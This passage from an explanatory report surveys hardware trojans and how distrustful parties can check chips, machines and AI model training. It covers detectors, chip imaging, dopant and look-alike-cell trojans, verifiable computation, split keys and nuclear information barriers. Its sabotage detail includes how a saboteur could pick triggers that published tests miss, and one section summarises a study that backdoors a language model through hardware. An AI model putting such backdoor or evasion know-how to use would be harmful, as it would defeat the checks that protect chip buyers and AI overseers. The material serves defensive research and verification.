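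Machine-learning detectors do this using features such as how often a net takes the value 1 and how hard it is for a tester to control. Many of their training examples come from Trust-Hub, a public collection with a limited number of trojans. Gaikwad and colleagues criticise one study for including the design under test in the training data with all its harmless nets correctly labelled, information a real buyer would not have.

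A detector may also perform poorly on a design it was not trained on. When Gaikwad and colleagues inserted the same kind of trojan in two circuits, the probability of its trigger signal being 1 was 2 in a million in the first circuit and 1 in a billion in the second. They therefore train the detector on the suspect design itself, inserting many known trojans and labeling everything else innocent. This mislabels any trojan the supplier inserted, but the known ones should greatly outnumber it.

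False alarms are a serious problem in this work. In a design with a million nets, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000. Gaikwad and colleagues reduced false alarms by up to 92.85 per cent by checking whether the suspicious nets formed a plausible trojan. Even a reduction that large would leave an engineer with about 700 harmless nets to examine while looking for a trojan that might have only a dozen nets.

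### Language models as testers and saboteurs

Researchers have recently begun using language models to look for trojans. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses one to turn the code that describes a circuit into lists of numbers representing its meaning. Other software then uses those numbers to decide whether a block contains a trojan, what type it is and which lines are responsible. To train and test the system, the researchers assembled more than 17,000 designs covering four families of trojan. This collection is much larger than earlier ones, but a high score on it would not show that the system could recognise other families.

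*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of a commercial processor, where the buyer has neither the netlist nor a golden chip. The researchers start with an open-source processor that runs the same or similar instructions, and look for events that rarely happen inside it, such as a particular kind of memory error. A language model then writes programs to cause these events. If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The researchers expect many of the same events to be rare in the commercial processor, so a saboteur might have used them as triggers.

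The researchers wrote the tests for mor1kx, then tried them on simulations of two other open-source processors, treating those designs as secret. The tests caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (83 per cent) in one processor and 86 of 101 (85 per cent) in the other. When a trigger needed several events, the tests set off between about 60 and nearly 100 per cent of the combinations, depending on the part of the processor.

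These percentages show how many possible triggers the programs set off. They are not detection rates, because a buyer would still have to notice what the payload did. Hasan and colleagues did not measure how often a buyer would notice, or how many clean processors a buyer would reject by mistake. Their definition of rare is also generous, since it includes signals that take their less common value up to 5 per cent of the time.

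Saboteurs can use language models too. *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses one to insert trojans into design files and adapt them in response to a detector. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), researchers added a trojan to an open-source hardware design that runs a small language model. In simulation, between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs failed to set it off. That is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a determined tester to find, since a trojan with a one in a million chance of being set off by each input would stay inactive through 100,000 random inputs about 90 per cent of the time.

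Hasan and colleagues have published their experimental materials, so a saboteur could run the same tests in advance and choose a trigger that the tests miss. The researchers suggest starting each program with random instructions to reach more trigger conditions. If the buyer chose those instructions after the chips were made and kept them secret, the saboteur could not run the exact test in advance.

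## What can be found by taking chips apart and photographing them?

An inspector who photographs a chip's circuits can look for a trojan without triggering it or measuring its power use. The gates lie between a thick layer of silicon and several layers of wiring, so the inspector must remove one or the other before photographing them with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and must judge the rest of the delivery from it.

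### Photographing a chip from behind

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, carried out one of the few public tests of this kind of inspection. They went in through the back of the chip, where they had only silicon to remove:

1. Mill away silicon from the back with a computer-controlled machine.
2. Dissolve what remains with choline hydroxide, which exposes the bottom layer of the circuit.
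3. Photograph that layer with a scanning electron microscope, in several thousand separate images.
4. Join the images into one picture, flip it (the view from behind is a mirror image) and stretch it to fit the designer's layout.
5. Cut out the picture of each gate and compare it with what the layout shows at that spot.

The ready-made gates in a layout are called cells, and filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy the gaps between them. Where the layout has a filler cell, the software checks the picture for vias, which appear as bright spots and would reveal a gate. It compares the picture of each gate in the layout with that of another gate of the same type on the same chip.

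The inspector therefore needs the layout but no golden chip. An older method, which the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis credits to Courbon and colleagues, used software to subtract a picture of a golden chip from a picture of the suspect chip. It did not allow for ordinary differences between chips or between photographs.

A picture of the bottom layer can't show changes to the upper wiring. To check for a cut or rerouted wire there, the inspector would have to strip the metal layers one at a time and photograph each, which takes much longer.

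### The 2023 test

Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), nobody could add a trojan to the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. If he changed a gate's type in the file, the untouched gate on the chip would look as though a saboteur had swapped it.

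He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four made it look as if someone had added a gate, and six as if someone had replaced one. That came to 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. His colleagues then inspected the chips without knowing what the changes were or where to look.

| Process | Cells | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
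| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells and few enough for an engineer to recheck by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. The Ruhr University Bochum team suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips would improve the results.

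These chips were small, and the 28 nm one had less than a square millimetre of circuitry to photograph. At the same speed, photographing a 100-square-millimetre chip would take one microscope about five months, although a faster microscope or several working in parallel would shorten this.

The test was also easier than a real inspection in one respect. Moos chose the replacements at random, whereas a saboteur would look for a replacement that is hard to tell apart from the original gate.

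### Gates that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the 2023 pictures to find out why the inspectors had missed three changes at 28 nm. A better microscope would solve the problem if blurred pictures were the cause, but it might not if the cells themselves looked alike.

To reduce the effect of blur, they located the vias in 50 examples of each type of cell and kept those that appeared in most of the examples. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions:

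similarity = vias that line up ÷ all the vias in both cells

If one cell has seven vias and the other has nine, and six pairs line up, then 12 of the 16 vias match and the similarity is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

Most pairs were easy to distinguish. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older cell libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. But one pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm scored 1, a perfect match. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Nearly all the look-alikes were opposites, such as XOR and XNOR, or a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

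Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in more advanced processes, but they had data from only one library, at 28 nm.

The second study's method found all 24 of the gates replaced in the 2023 study, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced gates fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. Moos was an author of both studies, so unlike the first, the second was not a blind test.

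The reanalysis also suggests that photographs have an advantage over most other evidence about a chip, because anyone with the files can examine them again years later. Rivals who had built a chip together could use the files to check each other's analysis. They would still have to be sure that the pictures showed the right chip, perhaps by all being present when they were taken.

### A processor with two wrong gates

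Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan for the Ibex processor that replaces cells with look-alikes, three in a 65 nm version of the design and two in a 28 nm version. The swaps make the processor's privilege check always succeed, so any program can read protected memory. The new cells connect to the wires at the same points as the old ones, so the saboteur doesn't have to move anything else. The team never had the altered processor made, but the 2023 pictures already show what nearly all its cells would look like.

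An inspector relying on such pictures would probably pass this processor. But a tester would catch it quickly. The trojan has no trigger, so any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed when it should fail. A version that stayed hidden until it received a secret signal would need many more swaps, and the researchers did not build one.

The researchers limited their attacker to such swaps. An attacker who could also add cells or reroute wires would have more options, but most of those changes would be easier to see.

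The remedy is easy if the designer applies it before manufacture. For the 28 nm Ibex, the researchers set the design software to avoid all nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A saboteur at the foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would stand out because the design would contain no matching cell for it to replace. The cells in each library have to be compared only once, and the slowest step for the 28 nm library took 20 hours on a laptop.

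Dorschel and colleagues would also like foundries to design libraries in which no two cells share a via pattern. Neither measure helps with chips already in use.

### Trojans below the layout

A saboteur can also leave every cell and wire in place and alter the silicon itself. A transistor depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to chosen areas of the silicon. Swapping the two kinds of dopant, n-type and p-type, changes how the transistor behaves.

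Becker and colleagues demonstrate this with an inverter, which has two transistors. One connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, giving a 1, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1, giving a 0. The saboteur changes the dopant in the first transistor, which turns it into a permanent connection to the supply. A second change, at one contact of the other transistor, cuts that transistor off from ground. The output is now always 1, while the wiring and the outlines of both transistors remain as the designer drew them.

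The sabotaged random number generator that passed its self-test worked on this principle. Becker and colleagues had to alter only four of the 32 transistors in a bit's storage circuit to hold that bit at a constant value.

They also designed a trojan that leaves all the chip's answers correct. It alters two gates in an encryption circuit designed to hide its data from anyone measuring its power use. In simulation, an altered gate used about twice as much power as a normal one when it processed certain data, and an attacker who knew about the change could recover the secret key. The change made the circuit no more vulnerable to the common power-measurement attacks the researchers tried, so an ordinary security test might well have missed it.

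Chipmakers can make such changes, since some already use misleading dopants commercially to protect designs from people who take chips apart. Becker and colleagues thought a saboteur would find it harder to work out the design and learn how the buyer would test the chip than to make the changes.

Dorschel and colleagues cite 2014 work by Sugawara and colleagues on making dopant differences visible in an electron microscope. But Dorschel's group expects that getting uniformly good pictures of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult, and recommends it only where the need for assurance justifies the cost. A buyer could save money by checking only the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number generator, but might miss changes elsewhere.

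Until an inspector has checked the dopants, a chip that looks perfect in ordinary pictures is not quite a golden reference for electrical tests.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose a saboteur has altered a proportion p of a large delivery. The buyer destroys n chips, chosen at random, and the inspection never misses an altered one. The chance that the buyer finds nothing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the buyer destroys 100, the chance that none of those 100 is altered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the buyer has to destroy 299. If the saboteur has altered only one chip in a thousand, that number rises to 2,995.

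Destroying 299 chips is expensive, and photographing them would take one microscope about 15 months of continuous use, assuming each took the 36 hours that Puschner and colleagues needed for their 28 nm chip. If each inspection had only a 50% chance of detecting the change, the buyer would need 598 chips.

The chips destroyed in testing make up a larger share of a small order. If ten chips in a delivery of 1,000 are altered, the buyer has to destroy 258 of them, more than a quarter of the order, for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. If a saboteur has altered a single chip to target a particular victim, a buyer who destroys half the delivery has only an even chance of finding it.

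Sampling works much better against a change to the masks. A foundry normally uses the same masks for the whole production run, so an altered mask puts the trojan in every chip, and a good inspection of one chip is enough to find it. Sampling would catch most of the interceptors and lone employees that Dorschel and colleagues consider, because they tamper with the design file the foundry uses to make the masks.

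To alter only 1 per cent of the chips, a saboteur would need a second set of masks and a way to run some wafers separately without colleagues noticing. Slipping sabotaged chips into the delivery afterwards might be easier. Vetting accredited suppliers partly guards against this by tracing who has handled the chips.

A mask for small chips often carries several copies of the design side by side, and a saboteur could alter just one of them. If the mask carries 20 copies, a buyer sampling chips at random would have to destroy 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. A buyer who knew where on the mask each chip came from would need to destroy only 20, one from each position.

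### Looking through the silicon

Inspecting a chip without destroying it would avoid the sampling problem. One technique, X-ray ptychography, can map a chip's transistors and wires in three dimensions, but it needs an X-ray source the size of a building. The owner therefore has to send the chip away, and someone could swap it on the journey. The technique is also slow, taking about three hours to scan 20 cubic micrometres, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*.

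The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang proposed a much cheaper method in bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. An ordinary camera with its infrared filter removed can detect a little light at the lower end of that range. Huang adapted a $180 inspection camera and shone infrared lamps through the backs of chips still attached to iPhone circuit boards. The light bounced off the lowest metal layer and back through the silicon to the camera.

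The method works only if the package leaves the back of the chip exposed, as many packages in mobile phones do. The pictures clearly show the large parts of a chip, such as its blocks of memory, which is enough to expose many counterfeits. Huang had earlier dissolved the cases of several memory cards of the same brand and capacity and found a variety of chips inside.

Individual gates are harder to see. An ordinary microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, which is about 500 nm here. Huang's sharpest early pictures had a resolution of roughly a micrometre. A gate in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so it would fill about one pixel. The pictures would not show a change of dopant or the swap of an XOR gate for an XNOR gate.

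About a year later, Huang had built a machine that photographed a whole chip in minutes. On 130 nm chips, it had a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On 22 nm chips, it could only show that any extra circuitry amounted to no more than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). That leaves enough room for a trojan, since two dozen flip-flops with 32 transistors each, like those in Becker's example, contain 768 transistors, and the 63 AND gates of a 64-bit trigger need about 378.

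bunniestudios therefore recommends combining infrared pictures with a scan test, which loads chosen values into a chip's flip-flops and reads back what the gates between them compute. A saboteur could design a chip to recognise the test and give the right answers while it lasted, but this would take extra gates. If the test is complicated enough, the chip will need so many gates to cheat that they show up in the picture. Huang presents this as a way to gain high confidence rather than a proof, and it requires the manufacturer's help. Manufacturers usually keep the details of their scan tests secret, and often disable the test circuitry permanently before they sell the chip.

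## How can people rely on a machine when no single maker is trusted?

Tests and photographs can both miss a trojan, and split manufacturing only moves the buyer's trust to the second foundry. Some engineers have instead tried to build systems that stay safe with a trojan inside. One approach is to check every answer from an untrusted chip. Another is to divide a secret key among chips from several makers, so that no single maker can steal all of it. Governments preparing to inspect nuclear weapons have a similar problem with their measuring equipment, and have tried designing it together and keeping it simple enough for both sides to examine.

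### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

A buyer could repeat every computation on a trusted chip, but the untrusted chip would then be of little use. The buyer could instead order the same chip from two foundries and compare the outputs. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) points out that this gives no assurance if the foundries collude, which is a real possibility when so few foundries can make advanced chips.

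They proposed a mathematical proof instead. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, which does the computation. A trusted foundry with older equipment makes a slower chip, the verifier, which sends the prover random challenges about its work. The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, each using only the results of the layer before. All the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime number, p. The protocol, which refines earlier ones, goes as follows:

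1. The verifier sends the input. The prover works through the layers, stores every intermediate result and returns the output.
2. The verifier constructs a polynomial that matches all the output values, and evaluates it at a random point. If the output is wrong, the result will almost certainly be wrong too.
3. The prover has to show that this result follows from the layer before. The result is a sum with too many terms for the verifier to add up, so the verifier checks it through a series of short rounds, with a new random number in each.
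4. The rounds end with a claim about one random point in the layer before. The chips repeat step 3 for that layer, and continue back to the input.
5. The verifier already has the input, so it computes the last value itself and accepts the output only if the two match.

A small example shows how the random numbers in step 3 expose a false claim. Adding up the values of f(a, b) = a + 2b + 3ab for the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1 gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The prover adds the two cases for b and sends the result, 5a + 2, which is a formula in a alone. The verifier checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed total, 2 + 7 = 9. It then picks a random value, say a = 4, for which the formula gives 22. In the next round, the prover has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 22. After picking a random value for b as well, the verifier evaluates f once and compares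 the answers.

Suppose a sabotaged prover claims that the total is 10. It has to send a different formula, such as 6a + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula is wrong for every value of a except possibly one. At a = 4 it gives 26 instead of 22, so the prover has to justify another false total in the next round. The false claim goes undetected only if one of the random numbers falls on a crossing point. The real protocol uses quadratic curves, which can cross twice, but p is so large that this is still very unlikely.

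For a computation with d layers of G gates each and |y| output values, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output is less than:

(log₂ |y| + 5d log₂ G) ÷ p

With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, 16,384 outputs and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the limit is 1,414 ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁸), or about one in 1.6 quadrillion. It holds for any trojan, provided the saboteur can't find out the verifier's random numbers in advance. In an ordinary test, by contrast, the tester has to guess what triggers the trojan.

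### When the proof is worth its cost

Producing a proof takes far more work than the computation itself. In earlier systems it took at least 100,000 times as much, and usually more than 10 million times. The idea is practical only because old factories are so much worse than new ones. Wahby and colleagues cite India, whose 800 nm technology was about 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

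The team wrote complete hardware designs for a prover and a verifier, then estimated their costs from simulations and published figures. It assumed a 350 nm process for the trusted chip and a 7 nm process for the untrusted one. The team had not yet had the chips made, but one of the researchers said in NYU's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* that they planned to build silicon prototypes.

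The baseline was a single 350 nm chip that did the whole job alone. For the number theoretic transform, a calculation common in signal processing, the two-chip system broke even at about 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms, mainly by saving energy. It also did about twice as well on a standard cryptographic operation when it ran several hundred of them at once. The trusted verifier chip used nearly all the energy. In a transform of 8,192 points, it used about 17,100 microjoules, while the prover used about 220.

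Outside a narrow range of cases, the trusted chip does better alone. The two factories need to be more than a decade apart in technology, and the computation needs tens of thousands of operations, with thousands of resource-intensive ones in each layer. The computation also has to translate naturally into additions and multiplications. Comparing numbers, manipulating individual bits or looking up data in memory can make the translated version enormous. A buyer who trusts a modern processor would probably do best to run the computation on that. Even where using the proof is more efficient than running the computation on the trusted chip, the system uses orders of magnitude more resources than accepting the fast chip's output without a proof.

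The verifier also needs random challenges and related values prepared in advance. At 10,000 computations a second, these would fill a 10-terabyte hard drive about once a day. Preparing them takes more work than the computation being checked, so the plan is to share each set among a few thousand verifiers. The cost comparison leaves this work out. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), counts the prover's work, the verifier's work and the preparation together.

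A chip can prove that its output is correct and still leak secret data. The Tallinn trojan, for example, leaks data through the power supply and would pass every challenge. Wahby and colleagues therefore require the buyer to isolate the prover from everything except the verifier, which might take separate power supplies and shielding. A prover can also fail to respond, so the system may need a way to shut down safely.

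Rivals who shared a fast chip would each need their own verifier and their own session with the prover. A record of one rival's session wouldn't convince another, because a prover that had the challenges beforehand could produce a false record that looked valid. One verifier design can serve for many computations, because the stored values determine which computation it checks.

### Sharing a key among several makers

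*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system that uses chips from different makers and never puts a whole secret key in one chip, so no single chip can leak it. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in each group is uncompromised, and the buyer doesn't need to know which one.

Each chip in a group picks a secret random number, its share, and the key is the remainder when the sum of the shares is divided by a fixed number. Real keys are enormous, but the method is the same with small numbers. If the fixed number is 101 and three chips pick 40, 75 and 30, the sum is 145 and the key is 44. A thief who has the first two shares learns nothing about the key, because the third share could still make it any of the 101 possible values.

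The group also needs a public key, which outsiders use to encrypt messages and check signatures. Each chip computes a public value from its share, and the public values add up to the public key. A dishonest chip could wait to see the others' values, then choose its own so that the total matched a key the saboteur already had. To prevent this, the chips first exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints of their public values, and reveal the values only after every hash has arrived. If a chip then changes its value, the new value doesn't match the hash, and the other chips stop.

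To decrypt a message, each chip applies its own share of the key and sends the partial result to the user's computer, which adds the results together, so nobody ever assembles the key. Signing works in much the same way.

Mavroudis and colleagues built a Myst prototype, a circuit board with 120 smart-card processors in 40 groups of three, with each group drawn from different manufacturers. It performed up to 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. A decryption took about 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517. Using a group instead of a single chip added less than 1 per cent to these times because the chips work in parallel. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one. Myst is much closer to practical use than the proof system because these results were measured on real hardware.

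Sharing also protects against honest mistakes. The Myst paper cites a study in which researchers broke 184 keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens because the smart cards that generated them had faulty random number generators. In Myst, one good random share is enough to make the whole key unpredictable.

### How the sharing fails

If each chip has the same independent chance of being compromised, the chance that a group of k is secure is:

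1 − (chance of compromise)ᵏ

If a saboteur has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each of three chips, and those chances are independent, the chance of compromising all three is one in a thousand. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that all three makers used the same sabotaged component, the overall risk rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Adding a fourth or fifth chip containing that component would hardly reduce it.

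Mavroudis and colleagues note that one company might design all the chips, in which case using different foundries protects against sabotage during manufacture but not in the design. All the chips also run the same program and use the same cryptographic settings, so an error in either can undo the protection. The researchers suggest loading the program at the factories, some of which they assume are honest, or at a separate trusted site.

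The saboteurs also have to work together. If one saboteur has compromised two chips in a group and another has compromised the third, neither has the key unless they pool their shares.

A single dishonest chip can still halt its group, because all three have to take part. The operator could instead require only two of the three, which would let the group survive the loss of one chip but let any two dishonest chips steal the key. Having 40 groups helps when chips wear out, but not if a manufacturer has sabotaged its whole product line, because every group contains one of its chips. The researchers put protecting the key ahead of reliability, since an owner can easily notice and replace a chip that stops working but may never notice one that leaks.

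Myst suits rivals better than it suits a single buyer, who has to hope that one of its suppliers is honest. Rivals could each supply one chip, made and programmed under their own control, so each would have a chip it trusted in the group. None of them could use the key without the others, so each would have a veto. That might be welcome in a treaty but disastrous in a system that had to keep running.

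### Nuclear inspectors and the green light

A future treaty might require a country to prove that the objects it is dismantling are real nuclear warheads. Inspectors could measure the radiation from a sealed container, but the full readings would reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore put an information barrier, a system of hardware, software and procedures, between the detector and the inspectors. The barrier analyses the readings and shows only a result such as a red or green light.

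The host country worries that the machine will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. The physicist Alexander Glaser, quoted in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), said that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can design one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to."

*AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) describes a machine of the same name that the United States and Russia worked on together. The two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the machine, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built it. The machine tested whether a container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.

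AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for unclassified test samples, and a secure mode, which displayed only the lights. The inspectors needed to know that the machine worked the same way in both modes. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the designers used two computers. The control computer registered what kind of container was inside and which mode was allowed. The measurement computer received no information from the control computer, so it performed the same steps every time.

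The designers had removed an obvious trigger for a trojan, but the readings could still act as one. A rigged measurement computer might recognise the test samples from their readings and give accurate results only for those.

VNIIEF demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room, so the Russians filmed the tests and showed them the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, the observers telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera", and each morning handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag. At one point they also chose which plutonium sample to measure next. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the machine displayed the correct lights for every measurement, and that it shut down as designed when the operators opened a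 door or cut the power.

The video precautions made it hard to substitute an old recording but revealed little about what was inside the machine. For that, the Americans had to rely on their knowledge of the design and on the test results. Thron and colleagues accept that such measures add confidence but generally can't provide certainty.

Luke (2010), a participant from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design a machine together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year early on and spoke by telephone every month. Luke still thought they should have communicated more, and said that the project took much too long and that many people left along the way. It helped that they had agreed at the start on exactly three things to measure.

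### The British and Norwegian machine

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier in 2007. They describe the work as the first such collaboration between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not share weapon secrets, so the first version detected cobalt-60 as a stand-in, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. A later version tested whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. The machine ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial electronics.

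*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, reports that the team tested its detector on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested the detector again on standard samples in 2014. By then it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object at a real site.

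A joint exercise in 2010 showed why the site matters. Norwegian inspectors visited a mock weapons facility in Britain, where the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors left unsure whether the host could fool the detector from outside, and a machine that both sides had built and understood would not have settled that question.

### A processor from the 1970s

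In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that nearly thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted information barrier. They attributed this to electronics too complicated for either side to rule out hidden switches. Their prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 1970s processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

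An old processor has two advantages. It has very little room for hidden functions, and its designers could hardly have planned to cheat an inspection system first proposed decades later. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. The 6502's process size is 8 micrometres, nearly 300 times that of a 28 nm chip, so examining every transistor is realistic.

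The prototype compares an object's gamma radiation with a template, a set of readings from an object known to be genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in group i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. If the template has 10,000 counts in one group and the measurement has 10,300, that group adds 300² ÷ 10,000 = 9 to the total. The object passes if the total stays below a limit the two sides have negotiated.

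Kütt and Glaser tested the machine on a cobalt-60 source, and on the same source with a little caesium-137 added. They measured each 150 times, and the scores for the genuine and altered sources were clearly separate. A measurement takes two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in an inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to read line by line.

The template is a golden reference and, as with other golden references, it is hard to know whether the original was genuine. One suggestion is for inspectors to pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile and make the template from that. The host then has to store the template safely because it contains secret information.

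A chip that looks old may be new, because a company still manufactures the 6502 and a host could put a modern circuit in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the chip's age or checking its circuit with an X-ray microscope. The machine also needs two newly designed cards to connect the detector, and both sides would have to examine the components on those cards.

### Choosing which unit to take apart

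Even with a simple design, both sides want to be the last to examine the machine before they use it. The host won't let the inspectors open it afterwards, when it may hold secret readings. Random selection is a way around this. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose six steps:

1. The two sides design the machine together.
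2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies that they won't leak secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement, and one or more to take home.
4. At home, they take their copies apart and compare them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen machine together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The inspectors can dismantle a machine that has never been near a warhead. The host cannot predict which copy they will use, so rigging one is risky.

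Suppose the host makes N copies and rigs m of them, and the inspectors take one apart. The host succeeds if the copy in use is rigged and the dismantled one is clean, which has a probability of:

(m ÷ N) × (N − m) ÷ (N − 1)

With ten copies, the host's best choice is to rig five, which succeeds 28 per cent of the time and leads to discovery half the time. If the inspectors dismantle three copies, the host does best by rigging two, and succeeds only 13 per cent of the time. Dismantling more can't reduce the chance below 10 per cent, because the host can always rig one copy and hope that the inspectors choose it for the measurement. These figures hold only if the inspectors recognise a rigged copy when they take it apart, which is far from certain with modern chips.

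An earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, warns against treating random selection as a "panacea". The inspectors still have to find any hidden changes, though they can take their time and work in their own laboratory. The copies also have to stay identical after the selection, but the chosen machine may sit in the host's building, far from the border, where the host has many opportunities to alter it. Seals and cameras help, but the inspectors have to trust those too.

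Making several copies of a large detector is also expensive. The paper suggests building it from modules and selecting among them, although very small modules are easier to swap unnoticed. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that people often invoked random selection without fully understanding the practicalities.

### What has to be true for each design to work

The proof system assumes the least about the untrusted foundry, which can do anything to the prover. But the buyer needs a sound protocol, unpredictable challenges and a verifier free of tampering. Myst does not require trust in any particular maker, but each group must include at least one honest maker. The inspection machines work only if people can understand the whole device and nobody alters it or its surroundings after inspection.

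Rivals could meet Myst's condition most easily, since each can supply its own honest chip. They could also combine the methods by applying joint design, random selection and dismantling to the verifier in a proof system. The verifier does much less work than the prover, so it is a better candidate than the prover's fast chip. But the modelled verifier still fills tens of square millimetres of silicon and is far more complicated than a 6502.

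The proof system and Myst also need someone to specify the task exactly. A transform has one correct output for each input, and the shares either add up to the key or do not. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a model that will never misbehave, so a proof about training could at most show that the computers followed the steps and used the data that the parties had declared.

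## How could rivals divide the training of one model, and what could each still slip in?

An AI model has no exact specification, but rivals might still be able to watch each other build it. Tim Freeman proposed something similar on SL4, an internet mailing list about advanced AI. One AI system could prove to another which program it ran by agreeing to let a new machine replace it. Both systems would monitor its construction and make sure it ran the agreed program. The first system would then hand over everything it controlled to the new machine and shut down.

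In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) discussed an arrangement in which two AI systems build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and assets to it. Dai compared this with a merger between two companies, which saves some of the cost of bargaining and enforcing contracts but adds the cost of supervising managers who have interests of their own. AI systems could avoid the need for this supervision too, because they would only have to check the new machine once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out which program an existing machine was running.

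Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied what such a machine should do for two players who have different beliefs as well as different goals. To serve both as well as possible, it has to shift weight over time toward the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. The analysis assumes the players already have common knowledge of their situation. In practice, a player could accept the rule and still worry that the other had tampered with the machine.

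Checking the new machine poses a more basic difficulty. Marcellino points out in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that an advanced AI's program is likely to be a neural network, and that proving things about a neural network may take more computation than anyone can manage. A reply questions whether this will still be true of AI systems far more capable than people. It is true of the leading models now, so rivals who wanted to watch the construction would have to watch the training.

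A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, proposes that the United States and China create a joint AI laboratory and keep it the best in the world. If they only promised to share their models, either could develop a better one in secret and hand over an inferior version. A joint laboratory would reduce that worry, but each country would then depend on a model the other had helped to train.

### How training produces weights

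A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights. In a language model, the first layer receives text in numerical form and the last produces a prediction of what comes next. Training software starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, example by example, to make the predictions more accurate.

Suppose a tiny model has two layers with one weight each, a and b:

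output = b × a × x

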